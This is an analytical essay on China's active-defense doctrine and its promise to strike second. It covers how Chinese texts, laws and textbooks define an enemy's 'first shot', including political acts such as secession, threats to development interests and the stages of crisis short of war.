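# China's active-defense doctrine and what counts as firing the first shot

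## Active defense and the rule of striking second

Active defense (*jiji fangyu*) is the basic military strategy of the People's Republic of China. Politically, China stays on the defensive and uses force only after an enemy has attacked it, but once a war is under way, its commanders may attack wherever that helps them win. The principle of waiting to be attacked is called *houfa zhiren*, roughly "gaining mastery by striking second", which official English texts have translated as "post-emptive strike".

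If China strikes only after it is attacked, its leaders must decide what counts as an attack. A missile hitting a Chinese port clearly counts. A declaration of independence in Taiwan is a much harder case, and some Chinese military texts treat political acts of that kind as an enemy's first shot. Covert damage to a data center that trains artificial intelligence is harder still, and the strategy's founders weren't thinking of anything like it.

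### Who makes the strategy

The Communist Party controls China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through its Central Military Commission. The Party's top leader chairs the commission, and Xi Jinping has done so since 2012.

China's closest equivalent to a national military strategy is a document called the strategic guideline. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who has reconstructed the series of guidelines from Chinese sources, lists four components in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (2018): the main opponent, the region where the decisive fighting would happen, the kind of war to prepare for, and the general principles for using force. In the 1993 guideline, the opponent was Taiwan, the region was the southeast, and the expected war was a local one under "high-technology conditions".

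Senior officers do most of the drafting. The commission has traditionally assigned the work to its general office or to the General Staff, with little direct input from civilians, and the top leader approves the result as chairman. According to Fravel, the Party can delegate this much because the officers are themselves senior Party members and it trusts them to stay within its political aims. The exception is nuclear strategy, which Party leaders have never delegated to the generals.

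Fravel counts nine guidelines between 1949 and 2014, three of them major changes (1956, 1980 and 1993). Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, writes in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that the commission appears to have set another after the Party congress of October 2017. The commission has not published the recent guidelines, so outsiders have to work out the rule of striking second from other documents, which differ a good deal in authority.

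### From guerrilla expedient to state promise

Mao Zedong set out active defense in December 1936, when the Communists' Red Army was small, had recently lost its southern bases, and faced repeated offensives by the Nationalist government. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he blamed the army's defeats on two errors. Some commanders despised the enemy, talked only of attack, and threw their troops at large cities. Others feared the enemy so much that they built defenses everywhere and never dared to strike at its rear, and so lost the central base area in Jiangxi. Mao's remedy was to give ground, draw the enemy in, and then destroy it. He called this active defense, "defence for the purpose of counter-attacking and taking the offensive", and dismissed passive defense, which only tries to hold a line, as spurious.

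Mao was writing about a war already under way, so his active defense sets no rule about who starts one. He thought it made no difference whether the Red Army's offensives were described as coming before or after its defensives. The Red Army was on the defensive because it was weak. Once it grew stronger than its enemy, Mao wrote, its policy would become "the strategic offensive alone", apart from some local defensive measures. Mao also saw political value in calling a war defensive, because this rallied people who would not otherwise fight. He pointed out that the Bolsheviks had mobilized for their October 1917 uprising under the slogan of defending the capital.

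The promise not to strike first came later, when the Communists had a state to defend. In 1955 Mao told Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, that active defense excluded preemption. Under the guideline that followed in March 1956, China prepared for a surprise American invasion by sea, probably on the Shandong or Liaodong peninsulas. Peng described the aim as "smashing the enemy's plans for a war of quick resolution" and forcing the enemy into a long war. Waiting was dangerous, because the general Su Yu expected a future war to open with an "atomic blitz" on cities, industry and military targets. The Soviet Union, then China's ally, was moving toward a first-strike posture, but Fravel stresses that China's planners did not follow it.

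The name "active defense" stayed the same through several quite different war plans. In 1964 Mao overrode the existing approach in favor of "luring the enemy in deep", with mobile and guerrilla fighting. The 1980 guideline returned to holding fixed positions, this time against a Soviet armored assault from the north. From 1993 the main opponent was Taiwan, which made the first blow harder to define. An invasion leaves little doubt about who attacked first, but the event Beijing most wants to prevent over Taiwan is political.

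The fullest public statement of the strategy is the 2015 defense white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, carried by the state news agency Xinhua. It calls active defense the essence of the Party's military thought and reduces it to three commitments. The first is to unite strategic defense with offense at lower levels. The second is to adhere to "defense, self-defense and post-emptive strike". The third is a slogan Mao used in 1939 about clashes with Nationalist troops, "We will not attack unless we are attacked", with a promise to counterattack without fail if attacked. The white paper bases the strategy on China's socialist nature, its interests and its path of peaceful development, and omits Mao's argument from weakness.

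*China's National Defense in the New Era*, published by China's State Council Information Office in 2019, keeps the slogan used four years earlier and the same pairing of strategic defense with operational and tactical offense. It also includes the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The English version changes "post-emptive strike" to "post-strike response", but this is a change in translation, not policy, because the Chinese phrase is the same in both years. English translations can obscure the rule of striking second. *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, quotes the principles for Xi's "New Era" as "defense, self-defense, and deterrence", which omits the rule entirely. The National Defense Law, which China's legislature revised in 2020, also commits the country to active defense.

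The slogan is also broader in Chinese than in English. The verb translated as "attack", *fan*, can also mean to violate, offend or encroach, and is used for breaking a law. Hsieh Mao-sung (謝茂淞), a reserve colonel in Taiwan's air force, reads the slogan in that wider sense, as a warning that China will hit back when someone harms its national interests. This is an adversary's reading, and the official translators chose the narrower English word, but the Chinese wording allows his interpretation. Neither version sets a threshold of violence.

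In its 2019 defense white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that the People's Republic "has never started any war or conflict", a claim that depends on accepting Beijing's description of its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a counterattack in self-defense. On Taiwan, it wrote, "We make no promise to renounce the use of force". It directed that warning at separatists and outside interference, and did not make it conditional on the other side firing first. This position can be reconciled with striking second by treating secession as an attack, or by treating Taiwan as a domestic matter outside the rule. The white paper does not specify which reading applies.

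Hsieh also argues that active defense has been turning into an offensive strategy as China's economy pays for better forces and Beijing prepares to counter American intervention in Asia. Mao's 1936 remark that a stronger army should give up the strategic defensive offers little support for this argument, because he was writing about a civil war that the Communists meant to win outright, and later leaders restated the defensive commitment while the PLA was growing stronger. Hsieh's evidence does establish that what China could do in a counterattack has changed, and the declared rule places no limit on this.

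### Defensive war, offensive battles

Chinese strategists, like Western ones, divide war into levels. The strategic level covers the whole war, including its political purpose, its opponents, and when it begins and ends. The campaign level, which Western armies call operational, covers a connected series of battles in one theater. The tactical level covers a single battle. A country can defend on one level while attacking on another. In 1937, for example, Mao recommended "tactical offence" within a strategically defensive war.

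If American troops landed in Shandong, for example, China would be the strategic defender, because the United States would have opened the war and China would be trying to keep its own territory. Under the 1956 plan Fravel describes, about a quarter of China's ground forces would hold permanent fortifications while the rest maneuvered toward the landing and counterattacked, so the campaign would be part defense and part offense. One of the maneuvering regiments might storm an American supply depot before dawn, even though the depot's guards had never fired on it. Tactically, this would be purely an attack, but it would be consistent with striking second because the American landing some days before was the first blow of the war.

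The rule of striking second applies only to the opening of hostilities. After that, the PLA need not wait for the enemy to act. The 2015 white paper's principles include an effort "to seize the strategic initiative" and proactive planning in all directions and domains. Such language is compatible with the defensive promise if the enemy really did strike first, though foreign readers sometimes take it as proof that the promise is empty. The problem arises when the two sides disagree about who struck first. A PLA commander who believes that the war has begun can launch a surprise missile strike on a distant base and regard it as a counterattack, while the people on the base would call it the first shot.

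### The Charter rules on force

Under international law, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers have long argued over whether a state may use force before it is attacked. The argument depends on the distinction between preemptive force, which answers an attack believed imminent, and preventive force, which removes a danger that may arise later. Preemption has serious legal defenders, while prevention has very few. An analyst's comments in a Cold War file of the Central Intelligence Agency, Allen W. Dulles's *Letter to Major General James H. Walsh*, similarly describe preventive war as forestalling a "somewhat remote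 threat" and preemptive war as following "unequivocal warning" of an imminent one.

Taken literally, China's rule excludes both preemptive and preventive force. Xinhua's *China's defense policy defense-oriented, peace-oriented* (2019) contrasts Beijing favorably with unnamed powers that adopt "preemptive military strategies and preventive intervention". On that reading, China's rule is stricter than what many governments think the UN Charter requires. But if a political declaration can count as the enemy's attack, the rule is looser than the Charter's, because a declaration is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading of Article 51. On Taiwan, Beijing answers that the island is Chinese territory, so Article 2(4), which concerns relations between states, does not apply.

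### How much authority each source carries

Much of the disagreement about Chinese doctrine comes from setting a colonel's article beside a white paper as though they were the same kind of evidence. The secret guidelines would outrank almost everything in print. Among public sources, a reasonable order is this:

1. Laws and government white papers. They state the position that China is willing to own before the world. White papers are also advocacy, and the government presents the 2019 edition as an effort to help foreigners understand its defense policy.
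2. Speeches by the top leader, who commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission. They can direct policy more immediately than a white paper, though the public often sees only extracts.
3. PLA textbooks, above all the several editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*.
4. Articles by serving officers. Many theorize "loosely and grandiosely" about information warfare, in the words of the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, and often speak only for themselves.
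5. Retired officers and media commentators, who may be well connected but hold no command and carry no responsibility for what they propose.

The textbooks need the most careful handling because the boldest claims about what counts as a first shot rest on them. Two institutions have published books titled *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. A sentence in the 2001 book is therefore the Academy's work from that time, and its omission from a later National Defense University edition neither repeals nor confirms it.

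Wuthnow calls these volumes "doctrinal teaching materials" and says they are not doctrine in themselves. The National Defense University has used them in courses for commanders at the rank of senior colonel and above. Their authors probably had access to the guidelines and other restricted papers, so the books may reflect policy that outsiders cannot read. Yet large parts are abstract and do not refer specifically to the PLA, so a general statement about how states fight can look like a Chinese war plan when quoted out of context.

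A textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its senior officers, though it does not bind the people who decide on war. An officer who learned that a political act can open hostilities may draft options for the Central Military Commission that reflect that idea, but the chairman can still reject them.

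## The textbook passage that separates a political from a tactical first shot

The idea that a political act can start a war is best known from one paragraph in the 2001 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, the Academy of Military Science's textbook. Two major generals, Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, edited the book, and the Academy's press issued an English edition in 2005. The English translation is the Academy's own, so foreign readers who quote it are not relying on an outsider who might have made the Chinese sound more aggressive than it is.

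### How the argument runs

Peng and Yao were addressing officers who expected to fight under high-technology conditions, against an enemy whose opening strikes might decide the war. A promise to strike second looks dangerous in such a war. Their answer has four steps:

1. Striking second "does not mean waiting for the enemy's strike passively". The defender should not give up "advantageous chances" in campaigns and battles.
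2. The term "first shot" covers two different events. One opens hostilities "on the plane of politics". The other is the first use of weapons, on the plane of tactics.
3. A challenge to a country's sovereignty can be a first shot on the political plane.
4. If "any country or organization" violates another country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, the injured country has the right to fire the first tactical shot.

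The argument depends on the third step. In the earlier example of an American landing in Shandong, the first blow was an armed invasion. Peng and Yao count something less than an invasion as a first blow, and they don't require it to be violent.

Suppose a neighboring state sends twenty engineers to a ridge that China also claims. They build a hut and raise a flag, and nobody fires. The next morning Chinese artillery destroys the hut. Most outside observers would say that China fired first. An officer who had learned strategy from the 2001 book could agree that China fired the first tactical shot, but argue that the neighbor had struck first by building the hut and that China had therefore kept its promise not to strike first.

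For Peng and Yao, the violator can be a state or an "organization," which includes groups without a government or an army. They give religious extremists, national separatists and international terrorists as examples of hostile forces whose challenge to sovereignty could count as a political first shot. A Chinese reader would take national separatists to mean those in Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang.

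The passage sets no minimum level of seriousness for a political first shot, so a survey ship that strays into disputed water and an armored division that crosses a border might both qualify. It also sets no time limit on the right to respond. The Philippines has kept a grounded warship on Second Thomas Shoal, which China also claims, since 1999. If the right never lapses, the PLA could attack the ship in any later year and cite Manila's 1999 decision as the first shot. The passage doesn't specify targets either. An organization may have no bases to hit, and the officer applying the passage has to decide for himself whether a foreign government that supplies it has fired a political shot too.

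The right Peng and Yao describe belongs to any country, so China's neighbors could claim it too. Taiwan's defense ministry has adopted a similar rule. Jens Kastner reports in *Taiwan Says We'll Shoot at Intruding Forces* that in October 2022 then-Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's military would regard an intrusion by Chinese aircraft or vessels as a first strike. Chiu later repeated that Taiwan would fire at intruding PLA forces even if they had not fired. Kastner links the policy to China's "gray zone" tactics, which put pressure on an opponent without open fighting, and to the growing number of PLA flights near the island since 2020. Chiu's trigger is narrower than Peng and Yao's because it requires a physical intrusion by military craft, but he too separates the act that starts the conflict from the first use of a weapon.

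### The case for reading it as self-defense

Western thinkers on war also take that separation seriously. An essay from the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, defends preemption on similar grounds. It argues that when one country detects another mobilizing to attack, the mobilization itself is the start of the war. A country that then strikes first is reacting, "even if it involves firing the first shot". The essay criticizes preventive war because no government can be certain enough that a future war is inevitable to justify starting it, and because conflicts often ease with time. It also criticizes the Bush administration for calling the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a preventive war, preemptive.

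A sympathetic reader can place the 2001 passage in this tradition. Chinese officers had watched the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led air strikes wrecked much of Iraq's command system in the opening days. A PLA commander who sees bombers and missile units preparing to do the same to China has a strong reason to strike before they attack. If Peng and Yao meant only that a commander may do so in that situation, their position would be close to that of many Western lawyers and strategists, though it would permit more than the literal wording of China's white papers.

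General Chen Zhou, a leading drafter of several of those white papers, gives this reading some support. In a 2011 article in *China Military Science*, he reaffirmed that the PLA was committed to striking only after the enemy had struck, and wrote that strategic defense leaves room for offensive operations and tactics. His work drafting public policy statements makes him a better guide to the official position than a textbook editor, but also gives him a reason to present it as reassuring.

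The Carnegie Council essay, however, requires an enemy who is mobilizing to attack, while Peng and Yao require a violation of sovereignty and territorial integrity, which can happen without any plan to attack. The engineers on the ridge may intend only to stay there. When an army crosses a frontier, the two tests give the same answer, and the passage describes ordinary self-defense. They give different answers when the violation is peaceful, which is the case where a separate political first shot makes a difference.

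### The case for reading it as a license to shoot first

The US Department of Defense read the passage less generously. Its annual reports to Congress in the later 2000s quoted it as evidence that Chinese strategists may count political acts, as well as the use of weapons, as an enemy strike. The department also argued that Chinese leaders had repeatedly "claimed military preemption as a strategically defensive act", citing the intervention in Korea in 1950 and the conflicts with India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. Chinese texts call the last three self-defense counterattacks. The department inferred from the passage and this history that China might strike first, perhaps far from its borders, to protect core interests such as its territorial claims.

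The war with India fits the 2001 passage best. From late 1961 India placed small military posts in territory that China also claimed. After clashes and Chinese warnings, the PLA attacked in force along two sectors of the frontier in October 1962. Beijing regarded the posts as aggression and its offensive as a response. Peng and Yao, writing four decades later, may have been supplying a theory for something China had already done. That possibility makes the passage harder to dismiss as academic speculation.

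Korea fits less well. China joined a war already under way in another country as American-led forces approached the Chinese border, and the case for intervening rested more on what those forces might do next. If Chinese leaders acted for that reason, they were preempting or preventing a threat rather than answering a violation in Peng and Yao's sense.

The passage permits something closer to armed reprisal, or the use of force to undo an encroachment, than to preemption, because in Peng and Yao's account the injury has already happened and the tactical first shot is a reply to it. Most international lawyers regard armed reprisals in peacetime as unlawful, so calling it reprisal does not make the passage more defensible. On this reading, a foreign government that fears a Chinese strike should avoid appearing to prepare an attack and also consider whether its flags, outposts or declarations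 could count as a political first shot.

In 2020 the Pentagon's annual report described active defense in more conventional terms, as a strategy that may include a preemptive strike on an adversary that Beijing judges to be preparing an attack. The 2001 passage doesn't prove this claim about preempting an imminent attack.

Friso Stevens, in *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, approaches the question through strategic culture, the habits of thought about war that a country's elites inherit. He rejects the official picture of a uniquely peaceful China and describes a culture that is defensive in strategy and offensive in tactics, with a preference for a surprise first blow. His idea of war as punishment fits the 1979 war, when Deng Xiaoping spoke of teaching Vietnam a lesson. But a preference for surprise indicates only how China might open a battle, not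 which act by an opponent would persuade its leaders to fight one. The 2001 passage is about that decision.

### Whether China could regard itself as already under attack

The most far-reaching version of the argument is that the enemy may already have fired the first shot. Dean Cheng (2015) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, made this case in *China's Newest Defense White Paper Suggests Fundamental Change in Perspective* after China published its white paper that year.

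Cheng began with a change in how Beijing described its security. Chinese defense white papers since 1998 had listed separatists, border disputes and American alliances as concerns, but had described peace and development as the trend of the times. The 2015 paper added that "anti-China forces" had never given up trying to start a "color revolution" in China. The term refers to uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. According to Cheng, this was the first time a defense white paper had suggested that the Communist Party faced a threat to its existence.

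Cheng then noted that the military guideline had a new label, "active defense in the new situation", and that small changes of wording in Chinese documents often change the meaning greatly. He also cited a 2012 Chinese book on command and control warfare for the view that modern wars now begin with political warfare and intelligence collection rather than physical strikes. Cheng reasoned that if the Party believes foreign forces are already working to overthrow it, it may conclude that it is already on the strategic defensive. Chinese operations, including cyber operations, might then count as active defense even though no foreign army had moved.

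Cheng presented this as a possibility, and his evidence shows no more than that. A government can call something a threat without calling it an attack. The same white paper repeats the promise not to attack unless attacked, so it evidently allows that a hostile campaign of subversion can be under way before a war has started. Beijing has not so far gone to war on the ground that foreigners were plotting a color revolution. Cheng's argument is stronger for quiet operations, such as intrusions into foreign networks, because officials can order them without having to tell anyone that China has been attacked.

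His two Chinese sources on striking first are also more limited than they look. According to a 2007 volume of the PLA's military encyclopedia, from the National Defense University, the PLA seeks to "gain mastery by striking first" when conditions permit. But as Cheng summarizes it, the entry applies once an adversary has begun offensive action. This is the familiar permission to seize the initiative within a war, though the entry notably covers strategic actions as well as operational and tactical ones. The other source, Chen Zhou's 2011 article, joins strategic defense to "the strategic counterattack and the strategic attack". This goes further than the usual formula, which limits offense to campaigns and battles. A strategic attack could mean carrying a war that someone else started onto the enemy's territory. It could also mean more, but Chen restates the second-strike rule in the same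 article, which favors the narrower meaning.

*The Dragon's Wing*, an article on the Chinese air force from the US Air Force's Air University, claims more bluntly that Xi Jinping removed the principle of "never open fire first" after he took command in 2012, and that he justified any future attack as preventive or retaliatory. This is wrong as a description of declared policy, because the 2015 and 2019 white papers, both issued under Xi, repeat the promise not to attack unless attacked.

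Peng and Yao's distinction suggests that a narrower version of the claim in *The Dragon’s Wing* might be true. An order never to open fire first is tactical, because it governs soldiers and pilots in a confrontation. Xi could relax it, for example by letting pilots shoot first at intruding aircraft, without changing the doctrine's political rule about who starts a war. *The Dragon’s Wing* treats the order and the rule as one principle, and so presents a possible change in rules of engagement as the abandonment of a national promise.

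### What happened to the idea after 2001

The later textbooks kept the promise to strike second, but the evidence that they also kept the distinction between a political and a tactical first shot is indirect. The Academy's next edition, in 2013, still includes striking second in active defense. Its main innovation is forward defense. Fravel, who compared the 2001 and 2013 editions, explains this as an effort to meet threats farther from China's territory, because Chinese interests had spread into the oceans, space and computer networks. Forward defense changes where the PLA would fight, but an officer could accept it fully and still insist on waiting for an armed attack. It also increases the number of places where a foreign ship or satellite might be thought to violate Chinese interests.

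Later textbooks put less emphasis on striking first in at least one field. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy*, the 2001 edition urged commanders in information operations to "gain the initiative through striking first" and to practice "active offense". The 2013 and 2015 textbooks tied military struggle in cyberspace more directly to active defense. The 2001 book was thus unusually open to first strikes in more than one chapter, so its most quotable paragraph may not be the PLA's settled view.

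The 2020 edition is part of the National Defense University's series. China Brief reports that Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the university's deputy commandant, led the drafting teams for the 2015 edition, its 2017 update and the 2020 edition. It finds the 2020 text broadly similar to the 2017 one. We can infer little from this about the Academy's 2001 argument.

Analysts should therefore date the two-plane wording to 2001. Those who quote it as current PLA teaching assume two decades of continuity between institutions that write separate books. The broader habit of presenting attacks as responses has a longer record. Beijing described its 1962 and 1979 offensives as counterattacks, well before Peng and Yao wrote, and Chen was still combining strategic attack with a promise to strike second ten years after them.

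### Where the argument becomes circular

Suppose Beijing promises to use force only after China is attacked, but counts any violation of Chinese sovereignty as an attack. Suppose it also decides how far that sovereignty extends and whether anyone has violated it. Beijing could then keep its promise in every war it fights by announcing a violation before it shoots. The claim that China never strikes first would be true by definition, so neighbors could learn almost nothing from it about whether China will attack.

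The promise still rules out a war that Beijing could only describe as conquest or as removing a threat that has not yet appeared. Leaders may also hesitate to claim an injury that their own officers or foreign partners would not believe. But these restraints come from politics and reputation, and a government that cared about neither could satisfy the rule just by announcing that it had been injured.

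Every state acting in self-defense initially judges for itself whether it has been attacked, as defenders of the passage can point out. But an armed attack leaves evidence that others can examine, such as wreckage, radar tracks and bodies. Outsiders often dispute that evidence, though they can do so without deciding who owns the land. To find a violation of sovereignty in a disputed area, they must first accept one side's claim to it. The engineers' hut on the ridge is an intrusion only if the ridge is Chinese. The passage assumes an answer to the territorial dispute and uses it to identify the aggressor.

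For the same reason, both parties to a dispute can use it at once. If a Chinese fighter flew over Taiwan's coast and a Taiwanese missile battery shot it down, the aircraft would have made the first strike under Chiu's rule when it entered Taiwan's airspace. Under Beijing's claim, the pilot would have violated nothing because he never left Chinese airspace, so the battery would have fired both the political and the tactical first shot. Each government could then order its next attack sincerely believing that the other had struck first.

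## Which acts can count as an enemy's first strike, and who decides

Peng and Yao's paragraph has no legal force. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the Anti-Secession Law in March 2005. It is the Chinese law that most clearly allows war in response to a political act, but it deals only with Taiwan. Other laws and textbooks cover a wider range of threats in vaguer terms, and much of what they permit falls short of an attack.

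### Three conditions for using force against Taiwan

The Anti-Secession Law has ten articles, most of them about China's claim to the island and peaceful ways of pursuing it. Article 8 sets three conditions, any one of which is enough for the state to turn to "non-peaceful means":

1. "Taiwan independence" forces, under any name or by any means, bring about Taiwan's secession from China in fact.
2. A major incident occurs that would lead to Taiwan's secession.
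3. The possibilities for peaceful reunification run out completely.

The Chinese and English versions in *Anti-Secession Law*, a bilingual text from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, differ in one important verb. In English, the state "shall employ" non-peaceful means. The Chinese word is *de* (得), which in statutes normally means "may". The Chinese wording therefore permits leaders to use force if they decide that a condition has been met, but does not require them to.

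The secession condition comes closest to Peng and Yao's political first shot. The clearest case would be a declaration of independence by Taiwan's president, but the phrase "under any name or by any means" also covers a referendum or new constitution with the same effect. Beijing would still have to decide what counts as secession. Taiwan has had its own government, army and currency since 1949, and Beijing does not regard any of that as secession.

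The condition about major incidents can be met before Taiwan secedes. The clause also does not specify who must cause the incident, so a foreign government might cause one, perhaps by recognizing Taiwan as a state. If China attacked on this ground, it would be acting on a prediction that Taiwan would secede. The attack would be preemptive if secession were days away and preventive if it were years away. A literal reading of China's white papers excludes both kinds of attack.

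The condition about peaceful reunification can be met without anyone taking action. Taiwan's government could leave every law and treaty as it is, and Beijing could still conclude, after another decade of polls showing little support for unification, that peaceful means had failed. Nobody would have fired a first shot, even in Peng and Yao's political sense, so Beijing would have to rely on the argument that Taiwan is a domestic matter.

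Lawyers disagree about how much the law matters. *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, Lin and Lai's report on a 2024 conference in Taipei, describes it as a legal basis for forcing unification. But according to the CSIS report, the legal scholars Yu-Jie Chen and Donald Clarke pointed out that the government could already do everything the law authorizes. The law also has no enforcement mechanism or independent judicial oversight, so no Chinese court will rule that a referendum in Taipei fell short of the conditions in Article 8.

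The law has nevertheless entered military teaching. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett 2016), a study for the American research organization CNA, summarizes four kinds of war that the Academy of Military Science expected in its 2013 textbook. One is a large "anti-secession conflict", which would begin when Taiwan's independence movement, with foreign support, crossed the law's "red line". The Academy wrote that this would "compel" China to use armed force. In the previous edition, Peng and Yao also held that a political act could start a war, but they based the idea on a general theory of sovereignty rather than a statute about Taiwan.

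### Development interests and the power to mobilize

For threats unrelated to Taiwan, the most flexible term in Chinese law is "development interests", meaning the conditions for the country's economic and technological growth. The legislature added it to the grounds for mobilization when it revised the National Defense Law in December 2020. Under Article 47, as given in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the state must mobilize nationwide or locally when there is a threat to China's "sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security, and development interests". It must follow the procedures in the Constitution and other laws.

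The law does not define development interests. While the revision was still a draft, Liu and Liu (2020), in *China mulls defence law amendments amid profound changes in the world*, an article in the state-run Global Times, connected the change to China's growing interests overseas. Those interests could include a mine in Africa, a shipping lane, or the supply of foreign machines to a Chinese chip factory. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese security policy, writes that the Party treats development and defense as one agenda, most visibly in technology.

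The original 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law (*中华人民共和国国防动员法*, published by Chaozhou Municipal Government) provides for mobilization when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, but does not mention development interests. The legislature adopted a revision on August 28, 2026, which took effect on October 1. Its new definition of mobilization, quoted in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), includes threats to development interests and aims at "a rapid transition between peacetime and wartime".

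These clauses concern mobilization, which a government carries out within its own country, though some foreign readers have taken them to mean that China might go to war over an economic injury. In the April 2026 draft of the revision, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), mobilization includes calling up reservists, requisitioning private property, and taking control of finance, transport and telecommunications. A Chinese official could order all of these measures without sending troops abroad. The authorities are supposed to lift them when the threat passes.

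The clauses on declaring a state of war are stricter. Article 52 of the National Defense Law refers to "resisting aggression," while Article 47 requires only a threat. Under China's constitution, when the full legislature is not in session, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war if the country suffers an armed attack or must honor a treaty of common defense against aggression. An embargo on advanced chips might threaten China's development interests, but it would not be an armed attack.

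Article 2 of the National Defense Law, in the translation published by China Daily, covers "State military activities" to resist aggression and also to defend development interests. Chinese law therefore treats economic growth as something the armed forces protect, which can support a more alarming reading of the law. But Article 2 only defines the law's scope and does not set a threshold for using force. Article 6 describes China's defense policy as defensive, and an official from the Central Military Commission's legislative bureau stressed this in PLA Daily (2020) after the revision passed.

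The distinction between mobilizing and attacking may still not reassure China's neighbors. In its *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War judges that the revised mobilization law could allow Beijing to take over civilian ships, drones and other assets in a confrontation short of war. Strategists who defend preemption often treat an enemy's mobilization as the real start of a war, as the Carnegie Council essay did. If China mobilized Fujian province, across the strait from Taiwan, to protect its development interests, American officers might conclude that China had begun a war while Chinese officials thought they were preparing for one.

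The PLA has come closest to treating an economic injury as grounds for force in the 2013 textbook. The textbook predicts medium and small wars on China's borders, which it calls "self-defense counterattack operations". The possible causes, as Kaufman and Hartnett quote them, include an invasion of islands, worsening disputes over maritime boundaries, and "large-scale plundering of maritime oil and gas resources". If a Vietnamese company drilled for gas in waters that both countries claim, a Chinese officer could call it plunder and call a strike on the rig a counterattack. The officer would be assuming the gas was China's, just as the artillerymen in the earlier example assumed the ridge was.

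### Core interests

"Core interests" is a diplomatic phrase for the things on which Beijing says it will not compromise. The fullest official list is in a 2011 white paper on peaceful development, and contains six items:

- state sovereignty
- national security
- territorial integrity
- national reunification
- China's political system and overall social stability
- the basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development

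A scholar at the PLA's National Defense University said Beijing had never before stated the six clearly, according to China Daily's *White paper sets course for peaceful growth* (2011). The sixth closely resembles development interests, so the idea that economic growth deserves the strongest protection was official policy nine years before the National Defense Law was revised.

The list names things of value, not acts, so it isn't a set of red lines for war, although governments abroad often treat it as one. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2011) did note that China had not given up using force to protect the items on the list. But people can harm these in small ways as well as large ones. A foreign newspaper that criticizes one-party rule offends against China's political system, and Beijing might expel its correspondent, but it would be very unlikely to respond with force.

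Feng (2014) points out in *What Are China's Core Interests?* that the items can also conflict. A war over a reef in the South China Sea might serve territorial integrity while wrecking the trade that development depends on. The list doesn't rank the six, so a leader can't use it to decide which to sacrifice.

The scope of each item is also unclear. The political scientists Zeng, Xiao and Breslin call the boundaries "somewhat blurred", even with the 2011 definition. When China published its first white paper on national security in May 2025, Xinhua (2025) listed sovereignty and territorial integrity among the "core aspects" of national interest. Goto, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, includes both Taiwan and maritime rights among the core interests the white paper covers. Maritime rights could include fishing grounds and seabed minerals far from any Chinese coast.

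### The stages between peace and war

PLA writers seldom describe a threatened interest as leading directly to war. Kaufman and Hartnett read more than two dozen PLA works on controlling crises, most of them published after 2007, and found that they describe a fairly consistent series of stages. A perceived threat to a core interest can start a "military crisis", which is still some way from war.

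| Stage | What it is | Military force | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A serious clash of interests in diplomacy, trade or another civilian field | Mainly non-violent | Keep it from becoming a military conflict |
| Military crisis | A confrontation involving armed forces that could lead to fighting | Deployments and threats, sometimes with limited fire | Steer it in a favorable direction |
| Armed conflict | A small fight between opposing forces | Low-intensity combat by part of the armed forces | Keep it from growing into war |
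| War | Large-scale, intense fighting for political or economic ends | Combat on a scale from one region to the whole country | Win |

Some PLA writers call the middle of this range "quasi-war" (*zhun zhanzheng*). Liu Xiaoli, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, described it in a 2009 book as confrontation in which armed force is the main method but neither side has declared a state of war. Liu wrote that such operations still have "the violent nature of war". In a quasi-war, however, the PLA tries to create the conditions for a political settlement, whereas in a war it tries to defeat the enemy.

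This middle stage matters for the rule of striking second because that rule concerns who starts a war. A Chinese frigate might order a foreign patrol boat away from a disputed reef and, when the boat stays, fire across its bow and then into its stern, injuring two sailors. Liu's book allows for both warning shots and "damaging shots" in a crisis to deter the other side. A PLA officer could therefore believe that China had fired first without starting a war, and had kept its promise. The patrol boat's government might well consider this an armed attack.

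The example also complicates Peng and Yao's distinction between political and tactical first shots. They require a violation of sovereignty to justify using weapons. An officer who thinks in terms of quasi-war may not need one, because on this view limited fire is a tool for managing an existing crisis. Some works in the CNA study go further and recommend missile or air strikes as deterrence before war begins. Others allow preemptive strikes early in a conflict to seize the initiative.

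Kaufman and Hartnett could not find a clear threshold between quasi-war and war. One National Defense University teaching text has a flow chart of a crisis, with a line near the top where "hostile military activities" begin, but it doesn't define which activities are hostile. Lieutenant General Wang Xixin, then deputy commander of the Shenyang Military Region, wrote in 2014 that the PLA should try to avoid war in a crisis while adjusting its deployments in case one came. Most armies would do the same, but these preparations look alike whether or not the government has decided to fight, and almost none of the PLA authors discussed how an opponent might misread them.

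Kaufman and Hartnett say they do not know whether these ideas have entered the PLA's operational doctrine. Most of the works are also more than ten years old. They are better evidence of how officers may classify a clash than of how Beijing would order them to respond.

### Who would decide

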